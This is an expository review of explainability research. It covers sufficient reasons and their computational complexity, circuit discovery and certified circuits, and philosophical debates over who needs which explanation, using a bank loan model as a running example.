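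A single decision can have many local sufficient reasons. Suppose a model approves anyone who has at least 10 of 20 favourable features. For an applicant who has all 20, any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. Yet Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, which in this example contains all 20 features.

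*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a proof that also shows what the result depends on. Suppose that two sets of features, S and T, each determine every verdict, and that two applicants, Ana and Ben, agree on the features common to both sets. Imagine a third applicant who matches Ana on the features in S and Ben on all the rest. This applicant matches Ana on S, and so gets Ana's verdict. The applicant also matches Ben on T, because any feature in T is either outside S, where the value came from Ben, or in both sets, where Ana and Ben agree. The third applicant therefore gets Ben's verdict too, so Ana's and Ben's verdicts must be the same. This shows that the features common to S and T are enough to determine every verdict. Since any two sufficient sets can be reduced to their overlap in this way, only one minimal sufficient set can exist.

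### When some combinations never occur

The proof assumes that the third applicant could exist. Suppose instead that all the bank's customers with low debt have a clean history and none with high debt do. The bank could then drop either the debt question or the history question, because the answer to one reveals the answer to the other. Income, debt and guarantor would determine every verdict, and so would income, history and guarantor. Their overlap, income and guarantor, would not, since someone with sufficient income and no guarantor might score 2 or 4. The uniqueness result fails here because no customer has the third applicant's mixed record.

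Simas measured this effect on a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits. The tree reads 16 blocks of an image, each with one of four levels of darkness, and was 76.7% accurate on images outside its training data. On the 510 distinct inputs in that test set, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, and nine different sets of blocks were minimal. Over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about four billion, reproducing every prediction required 15 blocks, and only one set of 15 was sufficient.

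For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions. Someone who removed these blocks after testing on the 510 images would therefore have changed the classifier without noticing. How much this matters depends on how the classifier is used, because some of the four billion inputs look nothing like handwriting. As with the impossible loan applications in the last section, an auditor has to decide which inputs count before asking whether a block affects the prediction.

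### Why the harder question depends on the model

For linear models, a question about every input is harder than a question about one, but Bassan and colleagues found that for decision trees and neural networks, the smallest sufficient reason is easier to find globally than for a single input. The table uses the complexity classes from the last section. Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ, just as coNP is the counterpart of NP.

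| Query | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason, one input | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason, all inputs | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant, one input | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this feature redundant, all inputs | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
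| Is this feature necessary, one input | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Is this feature necessary, all inputs | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

Linear models are easy to explain locally because an algorithm can rank the features by how much each adds to the applicant's score. A global question isn't about a particular applicant, so the algorithm has to find out whether a feature could ever change the decision. In the loan model, low debt changes the decision only for people whose other features add up to exactly 2. Only two combinations do, sufficient income alone and a clean history with a guarantor, and they are easy to find because the model has just four features.

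With many features and large weights, this becomes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose a model has weights of 3, 5 and 9, an extra feature with a weight of ½, and a threshold of 12¼. The extra feature matters only if some of the other weights sum to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do. If the threshold were 11¼, the feature would never matter, because no combination of the other weights sums to 11. Bassan and colleagues use this construction to prove that the global query is coNP-complete for perceptrons. The difficulty doesn't arise when the weights are small whole numbers, like the bank's.

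For decision trees, the local problem of finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is hard because a program may have to search through exponentially many sets of features. The global problem is to find a minimal set of features that determines every decision, and there is only one such set. A program can therefore start with all the features and try removing them one at a time, leaving each one out if the remaining features still determine every decision. The order of removal doesn't affect the result.

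Checking each deletion in a tree is also quick. For every pair of endpoints with opposite verdicts, the program looks for a remaining feature on which the two paths disagree. If a pair has none, two inputs could match on every remaining feature and still get different verdicts. A tree with 1,000 endpoints has at most 250,000 such pairs to check.

For a neural network, even checking one set is coNP-complete. However, the global search needs only about one check per feature, while the local search may need exponentially many. Software that proves properties of neural networks can perform these checks for small networks, so the global search is practical in some cases. Bassan and colleagues also point out that the global versions of the first two queries in the table are no easier to answer for a perceptron than for a multilayer network. They take this as support for Molnar's view that a linear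 model's weights help to interpret its individual decisions but may not explain its overall behaviour.

The global answer may be easier to compute because it contains less information. If a decision tree uses every feature somewhere, its global sufficient reason lists every feature but doesn't show how they combine.

A reader also learns nothing about the mechanism from a global query, because it still concerns only inputs and outputs. Programs A and B therefore have the same global sufficient reason, the same redundant features and the same completion counts.

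### Which components are enough?

The same kinds of definition can apply to a model's internal parts. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a *sufficient circuit* as a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when every other neuron is set to zero. A local circuit must do this for one input or a known list of inputs, and a global circuit must do it for every possible input. A *necessary circuit* is a set of neurons that includes at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks all of them.

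These questions do separate the two loan programs. The neighbour from earlier lacks sufficient income but has low debt, a clean history and a guarantor. Program A's final comparison uses two parts, the count of favourable features and the doubled income. The neighbour's count is 3, which is enough for approval without the doubled income. Program B has an income check and two tests, and the result of its "all three" test is enough for approval. Across all applicants, Program A needs both of its parts and Program B needs all three of its parts.

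The case of the rejected applicant shows a weakness in the definition. If an engineer sets every part of either program to zero, the program still rejects the application, because it rejects by default. The empty circuit therefore counts as sufficient under the definition, though it explains nothing. Critics of this kind of test also object that a component may never take the value zero in normal use, which is one reason researchers often patch in an average or a value from another run.

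Adolfi and colleagues worked out how hard such questions are for multilayer perceptrons. "NP-hard" in the table means at least as hard as any problem in NP.

| Question | One input or a known list | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Are some k neurons enough to reproduce the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would removing some k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ |
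| Would patching some k neurons carry over the output of another run? | NP-complete | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ |
| Do some k neurons include part of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, at most Π₂ᵖ |

Keeping the network shallow, asking only for small circuits, or accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. But some related questions are easy. For example, a program can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, because it only has to run the network and read the activations. The last question in the table also becomes manageable if the given set of neurons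 is small.

Neuroscientists also ask which neurons are vital to a behaviour and which small sets of neurons are enough for it. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) proved that both problems are PSPACE-hard for models of biological circuits. PSPACE contains all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is larger. Even simulating the circuit is PSPACE-hard in these models. The networks that Adolfi and colleagues studied are easy to run, so the difficulty comes from choosing the neurons and, for global questions, from covering every input.

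### Why circuits behave differently from features

For the same kind of network, the smallest sufficient circuit is harder to find globally than locally, but the smallest sufficient set of input features is easier to find globally. The difference comes from how hard each candidate is to check and how many candidates there are.

The local problem is easier for circuits than for sets of features. To check a circuit on one input, a program sets the neurons outside it to zero and runs the network once, whereas to check a set of features it has to consider every possible value of the other features. A global circuit has to work on every input, which makes each check hard. The program also has to search among many candidates, because the uniqueness theorem has no counterpart for circuits. Two circuits with no neuron in common may each reproduce the network's behaviour.

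Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker target, the *quasi-minimal* circuit. It is sufficient and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the output, but it may also contain any number of unnecessary neurons. For a single input, a program can find such a circuit by putting the neurons in some order and removing the first half. If the output stays the same, the program removes more of the list, and if not, it restores some. It keeps halving the interval until removing the first m neurons preserves the output but removing one more, the breaking point, changes it. This takes only about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons.

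This may partly explain why automated circuit discovery has had mixed results. The early automated method mentioned above tests connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such a fast method is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. If so, its circuits should often contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the test set. Other researchers have reported both problems.

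The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because the hardness results describe the worst case over all possible networks, and training might produce networks whose structure makes good circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show with a six-component network how much the word "minimal" can hide. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines its components with exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if an odd number of the combined values are 1 and otherwise gives 0. The components are

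- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0.

Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, and the whole network outputs x₂. In this example, Hadad and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it matches the network's behaviour by outputting x₂ for all four possible inputs when the components outside it are set to 0.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
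|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ changes its output, but it isn't locally minimal, since v₆ contributes nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example of a circuit that meets only the weakest standard, but removing any one of those five breaks it, so it is also locally minimal.)

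The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ looks as small as possible if components are removed one at a time. Removing only v₂ or only v₃ breaks the circuit, because the two cancel each other, but removing both leaves v₁, which works alone. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ cannot be made smaller, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither component gives x₂ alone. It still has twice as many components as the circuit containing only v₁, and shares none with it.

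If no single feature can be removed from a sufficient reason, no group of features can be removed either, unlike in the example of v₁, v₂ and v₃. This is because fixing more features never makes a verdict less certain. Hadad and colleagues call this property *monotonicity*, and circuits lack it. In the example, adding v₂ to the faithful circuit v₁ makes it unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds again if the test is strict enough. The circuit has to stay close to the full network for every input in a region, even when the components outside it take any values they could take on inputs in that region or a larger one. The proof also assumes that any mixture of internal values from different runs could occur in a single run. The example of a third applicant who copies features from Ana and Ben relied on the same assumption, and it can fail in the same way here. In the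 six-component network, v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so no run could set one to 1 and the other to 0.

When monotonicity holds, a single pass that tries to delete each component once always produces a subset-minimal circuit. Circuits then also have a duality like the one between sufficient and contrastive reasons. Hadad and colleagues define a *blocking set* as a group of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. A smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit.

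### Certified and sampled circuits

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues examined how well that works on four small image networks. One recognises handwritten digits (MNIST), one everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons in the digit network. In the others, they were filters, which detect local patterns in an image. The networks had between 8 and 72 components.

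For each network, they took at least 100 batches of three test images and searched for one circuit per batch. Both methods that they compared started from the full network and tried to remove components one at a time, setting the removed ones to zero. The sampling method accepted a removal if the circuit's output stayed within a fixed tolerance of the network's output on the three images. (For classifiers, the output here is the score for the correct class.)

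The certified method accepted a removal only if a verifier could prove that the same tolerance held for every image in a small neighbourhood of those three. A verifier is a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. Since verifiers analyse one network at a time, Hadad and colleagues joined the full network and the circuit into a larger network with a shared input, and used the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

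They then used the verifier to check the sampled circuits over the same neighbourhoods. The table gives average sizes and times.

| Network | Sampled circuits that passed | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
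| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits passed, which was almost guaranteed because the method never removes a component without a proof. The more useful results are that, on every network, most sampled circuits failed, and that the certified circuits needed only a few more components. In the digit network, a sampled circuit had on average fewer than one neuron that its certified counterpart lacked, while the certified circuit had about four that the sampled one lacked. This suggests that the neurons the sampling method found were mostly right, but that it missed others that were needed.

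A circuit fails this test if even one image in the neighbourhood pushes its output outside the tolerance, so a circuit that fails may still be right on most images and choose the same class. The pass rate also depends heavily on the criterion. When Hadad and colleagues limited the change in every class's score, 6% of the sampled digit circuits passed, compared with 73% when they instead required the circuits to preserve at least half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up.

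The size of the neighbourhood matters as much. Of the sampled digit circuits, 46% passed the original test with pixel changes of up to 0.005, but none passed with changes of up to 0.05. Certified circuits for the larger neighbourhood contained about 29 of the network's 34 neurons. A guarantee that covers more inputs can therefore require a larger circuit, which loses most of the simplicity that made it worth finding.

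In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues varied the values of the removed components instead of the input. They built circuits with those components set to zero or to their average values, then checked whether each circuit would stay within tolerance for any values the components could take on nearby images. Between 38% and 58% of the zero-patched circuits passed, and between 33% and 63% of the average-patched ones. These figures exclude checks that the verifier couldn't finish in time, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10. Certified circuits were about the same size, except for the digit network, where they were smaller, at 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero-patching. Replacing a neuron's value with a realistic one probably disturbs the rest of the network less than replacing it with zero.

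Hadad and colleagues also compared search methods on 50 digit images, requiring circuits to withstand changes to both the input and the removed components. The halving search finished first but left larger circuits than deleting components one at a time, which took longer. The slowest method used blocking sets to calculate a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time search were exactly that size, which proves that they were the smallest possible. One run returned an empty circuit, as in the rejected applicant's case, because the test happened to be satisfied with every component removed. Hadad and colleagues left that run out of the results. They also acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so researchers still have to rely on samples for large language models.

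## The view that the right question depends on who is asking

Pluralists argue that neither how-questions nor decision questions have priority in general, because which one matters depends on who is asking and what they need the answer for. A bank teller, a rejected applicant and a software engineer may all say they don't understand the bank's loan model, but each may be missing different information. The teller may not know what to type into a field, the applicant may not know what counted against them, and the engineer may not know whether the computer runs Program A or Program B.

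Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity: a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be whatever the person could cite to explain the system's output or an intermediate step, such as the states of a chip, the values in a calculation, or facts about income and debt. Opacity on this definition is always relative to a person. Program A's source code makes the program transparent to an engineer, but not to an applicant who can't read code. Zednik holds that many explanations of the same system are equally legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone, just as scientists can explain a person's behaviour by citing neurons, computations or beliefs.

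### What, why, how and where

Zednik uses David Marr's 1982 account of explanation in cognitive science to work out who needs which explanation. Marr distinguishes three levels. At the computational level, researchers ask *what* a system does (which outputs it gives for which inputs) and *why* that behaviour suits its environment. At the algorithmic level, they ask *how* it gets from input to output. At the implementational level, they ask *where* in the hardware each step happens.

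Zednik matches these questions to a list of roles by Tomsett and colleagues, who also used a loan system as their example.

| Role | Person | Main question | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters applications | What? | Which values to enter and which outputs to expect |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | Why? | What the output indicates about the risk of lending |
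| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why? | Which facts about them counted |
| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Why? | Whether the model links, say, a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Creator | Engineer | How? Where? | Which steps produce the output and which hardware performs them |

A teller who enters a date of birth in the wrong order will get a meaningless output. An employee who sees a score of 0.794 can't act on it without knowing that it means a fairly high risk. An applicant may have a where-question, such as which country the bank's computers are in, because countries regulate stored data differently.

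One of Zednik's examples of a how-question resembles the choice between Programs A and B. A network reads an expression such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right and calculates the answer, −1. It could work out each bracket before using the result, or keep a running total and flip the signs inside the brackets where necessary. Both methods give −1, but after the 3, the first has reached −1 and the second 6. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained secondary networks to estimate such intermediate values from the main network's activations. The estimates fitted the running total better. Zednik points out that this technique, unlike switching units on or off, doesn't show engineers how to change the network's behaviour.

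### The tank example

Zednik's why-question is easy to confuse with the decision question. A well-known story, which Zednik calls probably apocryphal, shows the difference. A network trained to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs learned to recognise the weather instead, because the photographers had taken all the pictures of friendly tanks on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks under cloud.

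Suppose the network labels a new photograph "enemy". The decision question is why this photograph got this label. One good answer is that the sky is overcast, and with a clear sky the label would have been "friendly". Anyone who could edit and resubmit the photograph could discover this. Zednik's why-question is which regularity in the world the network's behaviour tracks, and whether it is the one users care about. The answer is that cloud happened to accompany enemy tanks in the training photographs. Neither trial images nor a complete map of the network's circuits would reveal this, because it is a fact about how people collected the photographs.

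So Zednik's why-question is about how the model relates to the world, whereas the questions about behaviour and internal steps are only about the model. For the loan model, the why-question is whether people with sufficient income really are more likely to repay, and whether this will still be true of next year's applicants.

Zednik expects that a heatmap, which highlights the pixels most responsible for an output, would have shown clouds rather than tanks. An officer deciding whether to fire could then have seen that the label was worthless. But the heatmap shows only which pixels mattered, so the officer has to recognise them as clouds and know that clouds have nothing to do with allegiance. If a network relies on a pattern that people can't recognise, a heatmap won't answer the why-question.

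The distinction also reveals a problem with Zednik's list. Zednik assigns the why-question to applicants, but the example given, that a low income may lead to a refusal, answers the decision question. An applicant who learned only that income predicts repayment might accept the bank's policy but still not know how to get a loan. A rejected applicant first needs to know what counted in their own case, while employees and regulators need to know whether the model tracks the right regularity.

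### A bank of questions

Zednik deliberately ignores differences between people in the same role. Liao, Gruen and Miller's *Questioning the AI* (2020) found that the questions people ask also depend on their motivation, the stage at which they are using the system, the kind of data, and how serious and urgent the decision is.

The researchers first drafted a "question bank" of typical user questions from published research. They sorted existing explanation methods by the form of explanation that users see, and matched them to question types from earlier work on software that adapts to its surroundings. They then added further types, including questions about a model's data, output and performance, which brought the draft to nine categories. Next, they interviewed 20 designers and other staff who worked on AI products at IBM, and asked which questions came up among users. Of the 170 questions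 gathered, 124 fitted the nine categories and 22 were too specific to one product. The researchers sorted the remaining 24 into five new forms, such as questions about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later turned the bank into a guide for designers. The table combines the two papers' main suggestions and applies them to the loan model.

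| Category | Example | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|
| How | What is the model's overall logic? | Overall feature weights; a decision tree or rules that approximate the model |
| Why | Why did the model reject this applicant? | Feature attributions; rules that guarantee the verdict; similar applicants with the same verdict |
| Why not | Why didn't the model approve this applicant? | Counterfactuals; similar applicants with a different verdict |
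| How to be that | What would get this applicant approved? | Counterfactuals; similar applicants with a different verdict |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the verdict? | Rules that guarantee the verdict; different applicants with the same verdict |
| What if | What if this applicant had high debt? | Tools that show how the output varies with a feature |
| Data, output and performance | Which past loans trained the model? How should staff use its verdicts? How often is it wrong? | Documentation and accuracy figures |

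Some categories of question correspond closely to formal queries. The answer to "how to be that" is usually a minimum change, and the answer to "how to still be this" is a sufficient reason. But "why" is ambiguous, because the methods suggested for it include both sufficient reasons and Shapley values.

The "how" category also covers more than questions about the model's procedure. The methods suggested for it mostly describe global behaviour, which is the same for Program A and Program B. The designers said many users wanted only part of such a description, such as the most important features or whether the model used a certain feature. Only a few questions, from people with a background in AI, were about technical details.

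This is weak evidence that most people don't care about mechanisms. Liao and colleagues built their draft around methods for explaining opaque models after training, so it had little room for mechanisms. They also interviewed designers, all from one company, rather than users.

The designers often gave the highest priority to why and why-not questions, which users tend to ask after a surprising output. For example, users of a supply-chain tool needed to know why it predicted a late delivery, because they could do nothing about bad weather but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance last, which surprised the researchers.

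Counterfactual questions also ranked low, and only three came up in the interviews. The low ranking probably understates their importance, since few products offered such explanations and people may not ask for something they have never seen. One designer's "why?" question led to a counterfactual one. The designer complained that LIME could attribute a prediction of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold.

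The same thing happened when Liao and colleagues asked nine hospital doctors and research nurses what they would want to know from a planned system for predicting patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. Each asked between three and 12 questions. One participant, who had a lot of experience with AI, wanted to know why a patient was at risk, what could reduce the risk, what had happened to similar patients, which algorithm made the predictions, and whom the training data covered. So knowing that someone is an executor doesn't settle which explanation they need.

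### One readable model, three purposes

*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) defines a model or decision as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for a particular purpose. Nyrup and Robinson start with the purposes that matter in the discussion at hand, whereas Zednik starts with what each role requires. These purposes may include things the audience *should* be able to do, whether or not they want to. For example, a regulator might insist that applicants be able to challenge a rejection, even if most of them never try.

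Nyrup and Robinson test their definition on a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within a year. It was 88% accurate on data its developers had set aside for external validation, some of which came from another hospital. The model is a linear formula with nine inputs, such as the patient's age and measurements of activity in known brain areas. It is nearly as easy to read as the loan formula, but whether it is explainable still depends on the purpose.

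The model is highly explainable to researchers who want to compare it with earlier findings about the brain, because they can see which brain areas matter and look them up in other studies.

A doctor deciding whether to use the model at a new hospital, with different patients, has a harder question to answer. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty all affect the brain activity that the model relies on. If these are more common among the new patients, the model may not work for them, and neuroscientists don't yet know enough to say whether it will.

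A doctor treating a patient has a different problem. Suppose the model predicts no recovery but a blood test suggests the opposite. To weigh the prediction and the test, the doctor has to know whether both reflect the same process in the body. If they do, the test adds little independent evidence.

In the last two cases, a closer look at the formula wouldn't help, because the doctor lacks knowledge about brains and patients, which is the kind needed to answer Zednik's why-question. The example is good evidence for pluralism, because the same readable model is well explained for one purpose and poorly explained for two others. It also shows a limit of Rudin's case for readable models, since reading a formula isn't enough to know where it will keep working. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) has since refined the framework using research on AI literacy and on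 how people interact with computers.

### Explanation first, interpretation second

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, agree that people need different things, but they deny that this makes explanation relative to an audience. They argue that every neural network can already be explained. Anyone could in principle deduce a network's output from its structure, its weights and the numbers in the input, and such a deduction meets a standard of explanation that philosophers of science proposed in the 1940s. A bigger network needs a longer deduction, which may be harder to understand but is still an explanation.

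On this account, *interpretation* means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, so it comes after explanation, whereas Gambhir and colleagues put it before.

Erasmus and colleagues divide an explanation into what it explains, the facts it cites, and the reasoning that connects them. They classify interpretations by what happens to these parts. Suppose the original explanation derives all 16 loan verdicts from the formula 2I + D + H + G ≥ 3.

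- A *partial* interpretation still explains the same thing but changes the facts or the reasoning. Someone could derive the same 16 verdicts from Program B's two rules.
- A *total* interpretation changes all three parts. If the original explains why "D" affects the output, replacing "D" with "low debt" throughout gives a new explanation of why low debt affects approval.
- A *local* interpretation explains only some of what the original explained. For the eight applicants without sufficient income, the formula reduces to the rule that they need all three of the other features.

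An explanation is therefore local only relative to another explanation. A local explanation usually concerns a single input, but here a rule about eight applicants is local compared with the whole formula, and would count as global compared with an explanation of the verdict on one of those applicants.

Interpretations also differ in how closely they match the original. Program B's rules are what Erasmus and colleagues call an *isomorphic* interpretation, because they match the formula exactly. An *approximative* interpretation matches the original only roughly. "The model approves people with sufficient income", for example, is correct for 14 of the 16 possible applicants. Closer matches tend to be harder to understand. Researchers can train a decision tree to imitate a neural network as closely as they like, but for useful networks the tree tends to become very large.

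On this account, a partial interpretation can be faithful to the model's behaviour but not to its mechanism, because it explains the model's set of verdicts. Program B's rules would be faithful in this way if the bank ran Program A. An engineer who wants to know the procedure has to ask for an explanation of the procedure.

Pragmatists object that a printout of a million weights explains nothing to anyone. Erasmus and colleagues reply that, on most philosophical accounts, understanding something requires an explanation of it, so an explanation must be able to exist before anyone understands it. The dispute is partly about the word "explanation", since neither side thinks the bank should send applicants the printout.

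### Do people need an explanation at all?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, makes a more basic objection. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem itself, they overlook other ways to achieve those goals. For example, a bank could check whether its loan model disadvantages women by comparing approval and repayment rates for men and women, without explaining any individual decision. Krishnan also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method achieves it.

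Erasmus and colleagues answer that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop defining the term. Nyrup and Robinson concede more, saying that simplifying a system or training its users can be better than providing more information. They cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its users didn't need the tool to identify the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless. They wanted to know which data it used, how its developers had tested it, and which decisions it was meant to support.

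Krishnan's objection works best for aims that someone can check by measuring results over many cases, and less well when the aim includes knowing something. A rejected applicant can't learn from approval rates that they should find a guarantor, and an engineer can't learn from them which line of Program B to rewrite.

Starting from the aims can also lead back to interpretability. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models matters where it might prevent the models from working on new patients or doctors from using them well. Grote compares several remedies and favours models that are interpretable by design.

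Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue, similarly to Krishnan, that fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions depend more on an algorithm's *justifiability*, meaning its ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, than on whether its inner workings are open to scrutiny. This argument opposes prioritizing mechanisms but not explanation, because understanding why a decision is correct also requires an explanation, one close to an answer to Zednik's why-question.

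### Can a false explanation be a good one?

If an explanation is good whenever it satisfies the person who asked for it, false explanations may count as good. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in AI. For example, many rejected applicants might be satisfied if the bank falsely told them that it was lending less this quarter.

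Most pluralists can reject this answer. For Zednik, overcoming opacity means gaining knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to match the world, so the audience's needs affect only which accurate explanation is preferable.

Nyrup and Robinson's definition requires an explanation to be true only when its purpose calls for truth. They consider a coma patient whose relatives believe in astrology and ask why the model predicts no recovery. If the *only* purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, facts about the stars could be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this consequence but expect it to matter rarely, because in nearly every real conversation people also want the story to be at least roughly true, and an astrological story isn't. A critic can also object to the purpose itself, since giving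 relatives nothing more than a coherent story is paternalistic and may be manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson allow that someone could argue that a meaningful story should come first when a patient is dying. They think it is better to have that moral argument openly than to settle it through a definition of "explanation".

The bank's false reason serves no purpose that matters to the applicant, who might wait three months because of it instead of looking for a guarantor. But it might serve the purpose of reducing complaints, and the bank often chooses the purpose. Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to be true from the start, which rules out the false reason whatever the bank is trying to achieve.

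An explanation can also be true without serving its purpose. "Your score was 2 and you needed 3" is true but of little use to someone who has never seen the formula. A pluralist can require an explanation to be both true and useful, but the purpose still has to determine how accurate an approximation must be. "The model approves people with sufficient income" is accurate enough for a manager estimating next month's approvals, but it would mislead an applicant who has sufficient income and nothing else.

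## Can a decision be explained correctly if the mechanism is unknown?

The answer depends on whether the explanation is about behaviour or internal steps. A trial application can confirm that a guarantor would have reversed the loan applicant's rejection, but no trial application can confirm that the computer counted up favourable features, which Program A does and Program B does not.

Both camps can accept this, but they disagree about how much we can conclude from a correct claim about behaviour. People who want mechanisms object that such claims cover only the inputs somebody has tried, and that many popular explanations aren't reliable even for those inputs. People who are content with behaviour reply that a question about a decision concerns one input and others like it, which anyone with access to the model can test. Language models complicate matters because they will describe their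 own steps when asked, whether or not the description is true.

### What an attribution can't tell an applicant

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive feature attribution doesn't necessarily mean that more of the feature would raise the output, and that an attribution near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the feature doesn't matter. People often read attributions in these ways. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

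The main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. A method is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For each feature, Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the output along a straight path from a baseline case to the real input, then multiplies that average by how much the feature changed.

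A one-feature example shows the problem. Suppose a bank's score is the sum of one curve per feature, and an applicant earns £30,000. Linearity means that only the income curve affects the value for income, and completeness then fixes that value:

value for income = height of the income curve at £30,000 − its average height over the baseline.

If the curve's height at £30,000 is 0.6 and its average is 0.5, the value is +0.1. But the curve could be rising or falling at £30,000, since its shape elsewhere can keep the average at 0.5 either way. An applicant therefore can't tell from the +0.1 whether a pay rise would help.

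Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any attribution value and any behaviour near the input. Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to guess whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let p be the lowest chance of a correct guess among all models whose output rises, and q the lowest chance among all models whose output falls. Perfect guessing would make both equal to 1. The theorem states that

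p + q ≤ 1,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof requires a feature that can vary continuously, or at least take many values, and a baseline that includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but the yes/no loan formula isn't. For linear models, most attribution methods get the direction right.

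The theorem doesn't settle whether training tends to produce better-behaved models, because p and q describe the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They took 20 inputs from each dataset, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and tested whether attributions could predict how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that look only near the input, including LIME and the plain slope of the output, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did better than guessing on images.

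The plain slope is guaranteed to show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, but a useful pay rise may be too large for that guarantee to apply.

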